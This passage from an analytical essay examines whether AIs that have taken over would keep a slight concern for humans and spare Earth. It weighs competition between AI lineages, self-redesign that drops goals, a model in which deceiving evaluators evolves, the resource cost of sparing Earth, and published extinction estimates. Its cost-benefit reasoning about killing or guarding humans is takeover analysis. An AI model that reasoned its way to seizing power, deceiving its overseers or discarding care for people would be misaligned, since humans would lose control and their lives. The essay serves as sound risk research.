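At a workshop in San Diego in December, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued that fierce competition need not eliminate every drive except the pursuit of resources. He gave the example of plankton, which compete for light in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism with limited energy can't be the best at everything, and each species creates openings for others. When a species becomes very common, its competitors also gain more by specialising against it, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

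Millidge thinks human values arose from the same kind of competition. Groups whose members cooperate can beat individuals who fight alone, so affection and loyalty were useful, as was anger, which made people punish cheats. If many AIs compete, they might develop similar values. He lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings among agents who remember one another, and limits on computation. Limits on computation matter because a rule such as not stealing is a shortcut for minds that can't work out each time whether a theft would benefit them. But AIs might be able to work this out, and some might become far more powerful than others.

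Even if the AIs met these conditions among themselves, humans would not meet the condition of equal power. In what appears to be his own reply under the transcript, Millidge granted that the cooperation need not involve humans. The plankton example doesn't offer much support either, because frequency-dependent selection protects a rare type when being rare gives it an advantage, and it is hard to see what an AI would gain from being one of the few that spare Earth.

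His account of rules may be more useful to humans than his account of diversity. Suppose AIs follow a general rule against killing because it saves them from calculating every case, and the rule happens to cover humans. An AI might lose more by working out and maintaining an exception than it would gain from Earth. If sparing Earth is a disadvantage of only a billionth, any benefit larger than that would make selection favour the concern. This is speculative, and one commenter on the talk gave a reason to doubt it. When people adopt a habit only because it is useful, such as a way of keeping a calendar, they drop it as soon as it stops helping, and they don't need to be especially clever to do so. An AI might notice just as easily that its rule against killing no longer helps it in the case of humans.

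### How strong the pressure would have to be

The familiar examples of competition removing a trait involve large differences. Hendrycks describes male lions that kill the cubs of other males and so get to mate sooner. A lion that spared all cubs would have markedly fewer of its own. Assadi describes how farmers displaced hunter-gatherers, although early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. They won because farming supported more people on the same land. He also suggests that digital minds might lose leftover goals as the ancestors of whales lost their feet, but a leg dragging through the water presumably slows a whale by far more than a billionth.

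Tyre and Arnold give no figure for how strongly competition would act against a concern for humans, but Arnold's timetable implies one. As a rough calculation, suppose a caring and an uncaring lineage each start with half of all resources, AIs live a thousand times faster than people, and one generation passes in each subjective year. That makes 80,000 generations in 80 years. Ignoring chance, selection could cut the caring lineage's share to one per cent of resources in that time if the concern gave it a disadvantage of about one in 17,000 per generation. Doing so in ten years would require a disadvantage of about one in 2,200. With a disadvantage of one billionth, the caring lineage would still hold 49.998 per cent after 80 years.

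Faster generations may not be enough for competition to wear the concern away. Hendrycks thinks that millions or even billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. A billion generations, each with a disadvantage of one billionth, would reduce the caring lineage from half to about 27 per cent. But a billion generations in 80 years leaves two and a half seconds for each, and an AI can hardly gain or lose much in that time by sparing a planet. Rewriting an AI's code more often does not add rounds of competition for matter and sunlight. When generations are shorter, a rival has less time in each to profit from its advantage, so the disadvantage per generation shrinks accordingly.

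A larger disadvantage would close it, and the exhaustion Arnold describes could produce one. Earth is far less than a billionth of what the AIs might eventually own, counting galaxies they haven't reached yet. But while they have only the solar system, Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so a lineage that leaves it unused may be giving up a great deal. How much it gives up depends on what the AIs are short of. If they need rock and metal, Arnold's few decades could be long enough. If they need energy, they would gain very little from Earth's sunlight, because the planet receives less than a billionth of what the Sun gives off.

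## The view that redesign, rather than selection, decides the outcome

Christiano and Arnold disagree about how quickly uncaring lineages would outgrow caring ones. Other writers think the speed hardly matters, because an AI that can rewrite itself might lose its concern for humans within a single generation, even if it had no competitors. It might reconsider its values and come to want something else, remove the concern to save computing power, or build a successor so different from itself that the concern isn't passed on.

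### Thinking the concern over

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the argument about reflection in 2023, in reply to Christiano's comment on kindness. He granted that an AI of roughly human ability might care about what existing beings want, but doubted that it still would after becoming much more powerful and reflecting for a long time. He expected the concept of kindness to break down, much as the idea of a single continuous stream of consciousness might once people can copy themselves and edit their memories. An AI that re-examined the words "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" might decide that real kindness extends to every mind that could exist, and then see no reason to favour those alive in 2022. Habryka thought it more likely than not that he would reach this conclusion himself. An AI might also direct its kindness at some idealised human that few people would recognise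 as human. He speculated that a language model's ideal might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text.

Christiano read this as a kind of utilitarianism, in which an agent gives up existing creatures for the sake of better ones. Habryka said that wasn't quite right, and compared the change to losing belief in gods. Someone from a pre-modern society might find it callous that later people do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Later people do nothing because they no longer think the word "gods" refers to anything they could help. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI would still know that humans exist. It would have to conclude that "what humans want" is too confused an idea to act on.

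Christiano thought the argument, if sound, would also apply to people, and he did not believe that people who reflected for long enough would eliminate 99 per cent of their kindness to existing beings. Greenblatt thought it implied that humanity would, on reflection, choose its own extinction, which he found implausible. He said he might agree to end surplus copies of himself if the resources could do more good elsewhere, but would probably keep alive anyone who objected. He also pointed out that agents may make binding commitments before they finish reflecting, so a preference can affect the outcome even if reflection would later remove it. But an early decision to spare Earth would protect people permanently only if the AI also bound its later self.

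Another commenter doubted that it matters much how the AI reinterprets the concept. Someone who wants to do right by fish may be unsure whether to maximise their pleasure, preserve their habitat or leave them alone, but killing them is worse by all three standards. This argument works for any reinterpretation that is still about the fish, but not for Habryka's first example, in which the AI extends its concern to all possible minds and might use Earth's matter to run more of them.

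*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the AI's other preferences would endanger humans even if it cared about them a little. Christiano's measure treats a small concern as a small budget that the AI sets aside for humans, independent of its other preferences. The supplement disputes that independence. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power they would probably change it, for instance by getting rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetising animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

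Even without such edits, the AI would have to settle what "free people getting what they want" means. It might grant every wish, including the first one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. The supplement presents these as illustrations, because it says an AI probably wouldn't get even that far. A footnote adds that anything of the kind probably wouldn't survive once a young AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

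In several of these outcomes, people survive but live badly. Soares had conceded something similar in his 2023 exchange with Christiano, which moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive but warp them. He thought Christiano's argument supported putting the chance at one in a thousand or more.

Christiano replied that people who help others normally notice when the help is unwelcome. He imagined humans about to meet a weaker species that could talk. If the creatures hated what the humans proposed to do for them, he thought most people would try something else, though a few unusual utilitarians might press on. He argued that people can help someone without doing anything that person considers as bad as murder, even if they haven't worked out what the person would want if wiser. Soares answered that the creatures might never object. If their preferences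 were not very consistent, they could agree to each step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the outset.

Soares's worry applies better to slow transformation than to killing. People would protest if the oceans began to boil, but someone who changed gradually from a body to an upload to an edited upload might never protest. But Christiano's reply assumes an AI that cares whether people want its help, and an AI could acquire a concern for humans without acquiring that. Competition would not correct the difference, because an AI that keeps edited people on Earth uses about as many resources as one that keeps people as they are, so neither would outgrow the other.

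### Deleting the concern on purpose

Several commenters in the 2024 thread on LessWrong expected AIs to remove their concern for humans deliberately. One predicted that AIs would spend most of their resources competing with one another and would modify themselves to waste less. Another thought that removing a disadvantage of one millionth might take a lot of mutation but very little reasoning, if an AI had adopted the maxim that winning is the only thing that matters. An AI that removes everything that doesn't help it win can remove a slight disadvantage as quickly as a large one, whereas selection removes slight disadvantages more slowly.

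A third commenter argued that caring about humans takes computing power as well as matter and sunlight. The AI would have to keep modelling people, and would need to do more modelling the more they flourished. This would take up the largest share of its computing at the start, while the AI was still small. Their presence would also rule out mathematical shortcuts throughout its planning, much as adding a second arm to a pendulum makes the motion far harder to predict. The commenter thought that just working out how much sunlight to leave would probably use up more than the sunlight was worth.

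A rough calculation suggests that the modelling would be a trivial burden for a mature civilisation. Suppose an AI simulated every human brain in full, far more than it would need to do to keep people alive, at 10^15 operations per second each. Eight billion brains would take about 10^25 operations per second. Collectors around the Sun could power about 4 × 10^38, assuming chips that manage 10^12 per watt, roughly what the best chips do now. The simulations would use about one fifty-trillionth of that. The lost shortcuts are harder to estimate, but a factory orbiting another star would need no model of humans, and nearer Earth a simple rule to leave the planet and its sunlight alone could replace most of the modelling. And if thinking about whether to take the sunlight uses more resources than the sunlight would provide, an AI that already spares Earth has no reason to reconsider.

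The commenter has a better case about the early period, when the AI has little computing power and many people to model. But an AI also has a general reason not to delete its own goals. It would judge any proposed change by the goals it has now, and by those goals, a future in which it no longer cares about humans is slightly worse. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much the system wants them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), posted on Omohundro's website, predicts that autonomous systems will eventually want to redesign themselves completely, but to serve the utility function they already have.

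An AI's motive to preserve its goals protects a small concern for humans only as far as the AI values that concern. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for humans would also accept losing the concern if that gained it more than a billionth. But it could usually get the same gain by keeping the concern and not acting on it when doing so would take too many resources. Deleting the concern gains more only if merely having it uses up resources, or if others can detect it. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions, and an AI whose goals are open to inspection might be one. For example, its allies might refuse to share resources with a partner that could divert some to humans, in which case even a faint concern could put the AI at a serious disadvantage.

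Omohundro also describes an agent with one coherent set of goals. In the 2024 thread, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thought such an agent's most important goal would be stable, but found it much less clear where a mind with many goals would settle. He noted that humans don't live long enough to find out. In such a mind, the concern for humans might have no influence over what the rest of the mind decides to remove. Similarly, a taste for cigarettes is one of a smoker's preferences, but it doesn't stop the smoker from trying to get rid of it. Smokers have a strong reason to do so, however, while a saving of a billionth would hardly be worth the trouble of finding the concern, removing it and checking that nothing else had broken. The danger is that the AI removes the concern along with many other leftovers in a general simplification, without ever weighing it separately.

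### Successors unlike their parents

An AI might want to keep all its goals and still fail to pass some of them on. Exact copies would have the same goals, but an AI that wants to improve has to build something different from itself.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models evolution among AIs that design their own successors. In biology, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so a population can move back and forth among similar types. An AI, however, could design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, therefore represents the possible programs as an infinite tree. Starting from a single program at the root, each program branches into the successors it might design, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

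Harris writes *Q* for the table of probabilities that one program designs another as its successor. Each program also has a fitness, the amount of computing its descendants receive. If *y*(*t*) lists how much of each program exists in generation *t*, and *F* is a matrix of the fitnesses, the next generation is *y*(*t* + 1) = *QF y*(*t*). Each program multiplies by its fitness, and *Q* determines what its offspring are. Harris assumes that humans set the fitnesses by deciding which AIs get computing power. That would no longer be true after a takeover, but the equations are the same if fitness stands for the resources a lineage gains through its own actions.

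Before turning to AIs, he derives the Price equation, which splits the change in the average value of any trait into two parts:

change in average = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z′* − *z*)

Here *z* is the value of the trait in a parent, *z′* its expected value in the parent's offspring, *f* the parent's fitness and *f̄* the average fitness. The covariance measures selection, or how strongly fitness is associated with the trait. The other term measures how the trait changes between parent and offspring, giving fitter parents more weight. Suppose half of all AIs care about humans, caring puts them at a disadvantage of a billionth per generation, and one successor in a hundred permanently loses the concern, as in the earlier example of careless retraining. The loss from redesign is then 20 million times the loss from selection.

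Harris shows that fitness need not rise without further assumptions. If each program designs exactly one successor, evolution follows that chain even if every program is less fit than the last. Long-run success depends on what he calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation over an unlimited future. A descendant's exponent can fall below its ancestor's but never exceed it. When all these exponents exist, any branch whose exponent drops below the root program's has a share of the population that shrinks toward zero. If each generation has a single program with the highest exponent, everything in the far future descends from that program.

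A trait with a tiny effect on fitness could spread or vanish along with such a program for reasons unrelated to the trait. Suppose one AI discovers a far better way to design successors. If it cares about humans and its successors keep that concern, the concern spreads with the discovery. If it is indifferent, the concern may disappear everywhere, even though sparing Earth put no AI at a disadvantage. Borrowing code between lineages would weaken this effect, but Harris's tree doesn't allow programs to merge or reuse one another's code.

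Harris's main theorem adds a condition called η-locking, which means that every program has at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy of itself that produces only identical copies for ever. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach, and almost the whole population ends up arbitrarily close to that value. Without the limit, unfit programs can keep reappearing as a large fraction of the population. Harris applies the theorem to deception. If fitness is the sum of a contribution from real ability and one from deceiving human evaluators, and successors inherit the two independently, evolution maximizes both.

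The same proof applies to a slight concern for humans, with indifference in place of deception. Even if indifference adds only a billionth to fitness, the share of caring programs shrinks toward zero, provided that some line of descent reaches indifference. But the result assumes unlimited time, and Harris doesn't prove how fast this happens. At a billionth per generation, it would take billions of generations. His model also tracks expected numbers, so it leaves out drift, which could decide the outcome by chance first.

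One of Harris's examples shows what might happen if the disadvantage shrinks as the AIs get richer. One chain of programs has a constant fitness of 1, and another has a fitness of *t*/(*t* + 1) in generation *t*. The second chain's disadvantage shrinks towards zero, but its share still falls towards zero because the losses add up without limit. Losses that shrink fast enough have a finite total. By a separate calculation, a caring lineage that began with half of all resources and fell behind by 1 per cent in the first generation, with the loss halving each generation after that, would keep about 49.5 per cent indefinitely.

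Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out communication, coalitions and strategy, and that its programs cannot adjust their designs to the population around them. When an AI's concern for humans is slight, a more serious gap is that the model takes *Q* as given rather than estimating how often an AI that cares about humans would design one that doesn't.

Research on current systems gives a little evidence about whether a concern for humans would survive redesign, and it points in both directions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on how safety properties persist or decay as AI systems improve themselves. Further training can make a model more capable but less reliable at refusing harmful requests or protecting privacy. Traits can also persist unintentionally. In experiments on "subliminal learning", models passed on traits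 through data they had generated, even though the visible content did not express those traits. A faint concern for humans might reach a successor the same way, if the successor learned from its parent's output. In other experiments, hidden behaviours survived later safety training. But all these experiments involve updates to existing kinds of model, which are milder changes than a complete redesign. Gong and colleagues consider it an open question whether protections survive long sequences of varied updates.

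Some developers already keep something like Harris's locked copies. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), another survey of self-improving AI, describes a system that archives alternative agents as possible ancestors for new ones. Harris's one-way tree rules out going back to an earlier version. An archive would let AIs return to one that still cared about humans, but they would first have to notice that the concern had gone and want it back.

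How carefully an AI would check its successor's concern for humans depends on how much power it has. An AI running on a one-gigawatt data centre that used a billionth of its power for this would have one watt. A billionth of the Sun's output is about 20,000 times as much power as humanity uses now. An AI that expected to have more resources later might devote more to checking at the start, though that is when it would face the most competition and have the least to spare.

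A small concern for humans might survive redesign without a separate check. The AI would work hard to make sure its main goals reached its successor intact, and if it copied all its goals together, the small one would be copied too. The risk is greater if it rewrites its goals in a new form. *Rational agents have universal drives* predicts that self-improving systems will want to represent their utility functions explicitly, and a faint motive buried in a neural network could easily be left out of the explicit version. Ordinary rounding could also remove it. In single-precision arithmetic, a standard computer number format, adding a billionth to one gives exactly one. A competent designer would know how to avoid this, but would do so only if it knew the small concern was there and wanted to keep it.

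Redesign can eliminate the concern quickly even when selection against it is negligible. If each complete redesign had a one-in-ten chance of losing the concern, a lineage would more likely than not have lost it after seven, even if sparing Earth put the lineage at no disadvantage. A population that took its goals from one master version could lose the concern in a single update. But AIs that wanted to keep it could use the same abilities to lock it into every successor, and the number of generations after that would hardly matter. Most of the danger is therefore in the first few redesigns, which AIs would carry out before they were very good at checking what they pass on.

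## How much sparing Earth costs, with and without rivals

An AI that kept its concern for humans through those first redesigns would still have to give up some resources to spare them. Estimates range from a trillionth of its resources to a large part of them, mostly because people compare Earth with different things. Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light but contains a large share of the rock near the Sun. It is a vanishingly small part of the reachable universe, meaning all the galaxies that a civilisation leaving now could still reach. The share also depends on timing, because an AI whose factories are all on one planet has much less to spare than its descendants will have.

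### Sunlight and matter

The Sun shines equally in all directions, and Earth intercepts a disc of that light. The disc has an area of π*R*², where *R* is Earth's radius. By the time the light has travelled Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) of the Sun's light, given its radius of 6.37 million metres and its distance from the Sun of 149.6 billion metres. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors and let Earth's light through would lose that fraction of its power.

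Yudkowsky used this fraction in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which answers people who expect superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is about $77. Nobody should expect Arnault to give that away just because he would hardly miss it, since he would also need a reason to want to. Yudkowsky accepts that the sunlight is a tiny part of what the AIs would have, but denies that this alone would make an indifferent AI leave it for Earth.

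In comments on the essay, one reader pointed out that the real Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times as much. Another replied that a billionaire gives for his own purposes, not to you. Both remarks are about whether the motive exists. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI with the motive could spare humans even if the solar system weren't large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so powering everyone's would take 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

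His figure covers only the energy that bodies use. Plants turn perhaps one per cent of the light they receive into food, so growing everyone's food under lamps would take roughly 80,000 gigawatts. That is about four times humanity's current power use, but only a two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Keeping humans in shelters would therefore take far less light than sparing Earth.

Letting Earth's sunlight through is harder than the fraction suggests, because Earth moves. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so they would have to turn edge-on or move aside whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun. It would be simpler to leave out a fixed ring of collectors all the way along Earth's orbit. A ring as wide as Earth would take up *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 94,000 times the area of a gap that follows the planet.

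Collectors closer to the Sun would have to leave a wider ring open, because the Sun is a disc in Earth's sky and light from all parts of it has to get through. At Mercury's distance, the ring would have to take up about 0.7 per cent of the sphere. But the AI need not lose that much power, because a second set of collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch the light that passed through the ring and missed the planet. Sparing Earth would then mostly mean building more hardware. A commenter on *on eating the sun*, a LessWrong essay about AIs dismantling the Sun for material, thought a civilisation capable of that could instead light Earth artificially with less than a billionth of the Sun's normal output, and people on the surface would hardly notice the difference.

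Earth's share of the available matter depends even more on what it is compared with. The planet has half the rocky planets' mass, but only 0.2 per cent of the mass of all the planets and three millionths of the mass of the Sun. *On eating the sun* argues that the Sun matters most, because the physical limits on computation depend on how much mass and energy a computer contains, and the Sun has nearly all the mass and energy within four light-years. A commenter replied that pulling the Sun apart would take as much energy as it puts out in on the order of 20 million years. Heat already inside the Sun would supply half of that energy, but supplying the rest would still take a long time. Until AIs finished, the planets would be the matter they could use, and Earth would be a sizeable part of that.

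Even so, an AI has better places than Earth to get material for solar collectors. By a rough calculation, Mercury's mass spread over a sphere at its own distance from the Sun would come to nearly 8 kilograms per square metre, plenty for thin mirrors. Taking Earth apart would also use about seven times as much energy per kilogram, because its gravity is stronger. Earth is valuable mainly because the factories, power stations and data centres are already there. A commenter on *on eating the sun* similarly argued that the real sacrifice is giving up the chance to bulldoze Earth immediately and turn it into the most efficient industrial base possible.

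### The delay to an AI without rivals

An AI with no rivals can compare Earth with everything it will ever own, and the sunlight reaching Earth is a tiny fraction of that. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and that all the stars within reach emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which makes Earth's share about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. Letting humans keep the whole Sun would mean giving up one star out of at least 10²¹. Christiano and Greenblatt arrive at much larger fractions because they count the time the AI would lose at the start.

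Christiano expects the danger to come from rapid industrial growth wrecking the climate, well before anyone encloses the Sun. Nearly all the energy industry uses becomes heat, which Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. If industry gave off 60 times as much heat as humanity does now, that heat would equal roughly one per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs and would directly warm the planet by about 0.6°C. Industry that doubled every month would reach that level in six months. An indifferent AI could keep expanding industry on Earth until its own machines overheated, perhaps after another thousandfold increase, or ten more doublings. An AI that spared Earth would have to do that expansion in space, and how much longer this took would depend on how quickly it could get industry started there.

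Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth rests on his guess that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. In the same comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he added that people who expect AI to improve as suddenly as Soares and Yudkowsky do should expect a delay of hours or days. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gave separate figures for different ways of keeping people alive:

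- Keeping humans physically alive by some means, including shelters, would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.
- Sparing Earth takes more than shelters do, but still probably less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.
- Keeping humans only as uploads might take about a trillionth, or less.

Ord's work makes it possible to check whether the delays fit the fractions. Even at the speed of light, the limit that cosmic expansion puts on travel is now 16.5 billion light-years away, measured by where galaxies are at present, and it moves inwards by about one light-year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is three parts in 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5.5 billion. (Ord rounds this to one in 5 billion, and puts it at about 3 galaxies a year out of 20 billion.) At that rate, the losses from various delays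 are:

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 days | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5½ years | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

A month's delay is well within Christiano's range. Greenblatt's trillionth for uploads corresponds to a delay of about two days, and his billionth for sparing Earth to five and a half years. He has separately guessed that growing in space instead of destroying Earth would take less than three extra years, and probably less than one, so even his upper limit is well under five and a half. For shelters, he imagines an AI that expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build them, pauses for as long as it takes to bring people inside, and then continues expanding.

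The rate of loss is fairly secure. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić and colleagues), which used older measurements, put the limit of reachable space at 4,740 megaparsecs, or 15.5 billion light-years, which would make the yearly loss about 7 per cent larger. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, as does Ord (redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light). A civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but a year's delay would lose it nearly the same proportion. Ord warns that all this assumes the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, which some evidence puts in doubt.

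Estimates of the number of galaxies lost to a delay are much less certain than estimates of the fraction lost. A commenter on *on eating the sun* calculated that a two-year delay would put 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the universe out of reach, which agrees well with Ord, but converted this to 200 galaxies, while Ord's count gives about seven. The commenter found the loss of 200 galaxies, or 80 trillion stars, horrifying. An AI that thinks in absolute numbers might agree, but one with a residual concern of one billionth would accept the loss.

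Habryka, however, wrote in the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) that an AI would lose a non-trivial fraction of the future if it had to start from a planet it couldn't fully convert. Matolcsi would be surprised by a delay of more than a year, and thought a year's delay would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the universe. Ord's rate implies a loss about 50 times smaller than that. Habryka then granted that the loss might be small for an AI already certain of victory. He worried more about risk, because during an extra year someone could build another hostile AI or an asteroid could hit.

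Risk of that kind can easily outweigh the lost galaxies. If a month's delay adds a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, the AI gives up a millionth of what it expects to own, 66,000 times what it loses to cosmic expansion in that month. Impatience can also outweigh the lost galaxies. An AI that values everything one per cent less for each year of waiting would count a month's delay as a loss of 0.08 per cent. A residual concern of one billionth would justify a month's delay only if the AI's discount rate were below about one part in 80 million per year. Few human institutions are nearly that patient, though an AI with billions of years ahead of it might be.

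Impatience is the first of three exceptions Greenblatt makes to his claim that a tiny motive would be enough. The second is an industrial race among AIs that can't coordinate, if keeping humans alive would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. The third is that the AI might never get round to keeping humans alive. People and organisations almost never handle very small priorities well when those priorities take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might do better, and he considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

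He put the chance that such exceptions would defeat a small motive at about 20 per cent, and the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive at perhaps 85 per cent. Together these give roughly a 70 per cent chance that AIs have such a motive and that it is enough. But the 85 per cent includes AIs that would keep humans alive because someone else compensates them. Using his later figure of 35 per cent for AIs that care of their own accord lowers the result to 28 per cent.

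Greenblatt also gave a 30 per cent chance that the AI would have a much stronger motive to spare humans, enough to give up more than a thousandth of its resources, which would overcome most of the exceptions. After adjusting for that, he estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people and 15 per cent that it kills everyone. When he included violence during the takeover and AIs that actively want people dead, his estimate of extinction rose to about 25 per cent, with about half of all living people dying on average. All these figures assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. He described the post as low-effort notes. He later raised his estimates for industrial expansion to about 35 per cent for most people dying and 25 per cent for something like extinction.

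### The same delay against a rival

Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that grow exponentially at the same rate, and one of them loses a month by sparing Earth. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt calculates this case. If resources double every *T* months, the AI that waited will own 2^(−1/*T*) times as much as its rival from then on. The table also includes a two-day delay, which corresponds to a trillionth of the reachable universe.

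| Resources double every | Behind the rival after a 2-day delay | Behind the rival after a 1-month delay | Share of the joint total after a 1-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.4% | 6% | 49% |
| Month | 4% | 50% | 33% |
| Week | 18% | 95% | 5% |

Even the smallest loss from a month's delay, 6 per cent, is nearly four billion times the fraction that an AI without rivals loses from the same delay. The two AIs together lose hardly any of this, because the rival gets almost all the galaxies that the delayed AI loses.

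This is why Christiano made an exception for AIs in conflict. In his reply to Soares, he considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs would not have to dislike people for this to happen. If resources doubled every month, an AI that delayed two days to upload everyone would fall 4 per cent behind its rivals, and an AI with a residual concern for humans of one thousandth would not accept that loss.

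Soares doubted that such contests would last long. He thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage, and suspected that this was the source of the disagreement. If he is right, the figures for an AI without rivals would soon apply. By Christiano's estimate, such a sudden takeover would also shorten the delay to hours or days, so sparing Earth would take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less. Sparing Earth would therefore require the least concern for humans in the kind of takeover that Soares and Yudkowsky expect. They still expect people to die because they doubt that the AI would have any such concern.

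The table probably overstates the loss in most cases, because it assumes that the caring AI stops growing for a month. An AI that already had factories on the Moon or Mercury could keep running them at full speed, which would shorten the effective delay. It could also catch up later if its rival ran out of room and slowed down, unless the rival had already taken the remaining room. And if the two had agreed beforehand how to divide the stars, a month's lead would not entitle either to a larger share.

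An agreement to wait would do even more. If every AI with industry on Earth paused for the same month, none would fall behind, and together they would lose 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe. *On eating the sun* similarly argues that a coordinated group of AIs would act like a single agent and might avoid steps that are hard to reverse, while in an uncoordinated group, an AI that built more machines sooner would gain an advantage over the others. The author expects even the coordinated group to dismantle the Sun eventually, but with less pressure to hurry.

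How much the AIs' economy has grown by the time they decide whether to spare Earth matters almost as much as whether they have rivals. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI willing to pay a dollar for your survival. In an economy that is rapidly taking Earth apart, air, food and a protected place to live become complicated to produce, and a dollar doesn't buy them. But if the AI devotes a fixed share of its resources to human survival, the amount it spends grows with the economy. Suppose a shelter takes ten tonnes of material per person. Sheltering everyone would take 80 billion tonnes, which is between two and three years of the world's present concrete production. An industry a thousand times larger could supply that in about a day. If industry doubles every month, it reaches that size in ten months, so human survival depends heavily on whether the planet stays livable that long.

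### Guarding against humans

Humans left alive might interfere with the AI. Soares argued that a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing everyone sounds easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. Christiano thought the resources needed for prevention would be negligible for a very powerful AI. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, he wrote, could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humans well below one in a billion. Shulman added that several superintelligent police for every person would use few resources compared with people's own bodies.

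A rough calculation supports them for an AI that can use the Sun's whole output. If guarding each person took a kilowatt, ten times what a human body uses, the total would be 8,000 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. But that is also about 40 per cent of all the power humanity uses today, so an AI that had only just taken over could not guard people that closely and build much else. It would need a method that used less power, such as controlling the factories that make advanced chips and any power supply large enough to train another AI.

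The risk that remains could matter more than the guards themselves. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is equivalent to losing a billionth of everything, which is 66 times as much as the universe's expansion puts out of reach during a month's delay. The true loss may be well below that, because Christiano's one in a billion refers to serious inconvenience rather than total loss. The expected loss is much larger while the AI is still fighting for control. If leaving people alive lowered its chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, it would give up a thousandth of what it could expect to own, a million times more than an AI with a residual concern of one billionth would accept.

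Greenblatt agrees that a very small motive is unlikely to prevent deaths of this kind. He guessed that even if industrial expansion didn't wipe out humanity, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Weaker AIs would be more dangerous because they would have more trouble ensuring victory without mass killing. But an AI that needed human allies for a while might do better by killing fewer people.

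Guarding the humans also affects rivals differently than delay does. A new superintelligence built by humans would threaten every AI in the solar system, so an AI that guards the humans protects its rivals too, even if they supply none of the power. If they refused to contribute, the lineage that cared about humans would fall slightly further behind. But the rivals would have a reason to help, at least if attacking the humans meant fighting the AI that protected those humans.

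### Costs that recur and costs that end

The month's delay happens only once. In the slowest case in the table, it reduces the caring lineage's share from 50 per cent to 49 per cent. If the lineage then grows as fast as its rival, its share stays at 49 per cent however many generations follow, apart from the effects of chance.

An AI that leaves Earth its sunlight gives up that power continually, but the disadvantage adds up to very little. Growing from humanity's present power use to the full output of the Sun takes about 44 doublings. If a lineage always reinvested all its power in growth except for 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it, the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, it would end up about 14 parts in a billion behind a rival that reinvested everything. Even that is too high, because an AI that wants more power can put its next collector somewhere else until collectors catch nearly all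 the rest of the Sun's light.

Losing the use of Earth's matter could be a more lasting burden while the AIs are confined to the solar system. If two lineages divided the rocky planets equally by mass, and the one that cares about humans took Earth as its half and spared it, that lineage would have no planetary rock to build with. It would do better to insist that both leave Earth out of the division, or to seek material from moons and asteroids. Once AIs can take matter from the Sun or other stars, the loss shrinks to three millionths of one star's mass, and it becomes a negligible share of the lineage's holdings as they grow.

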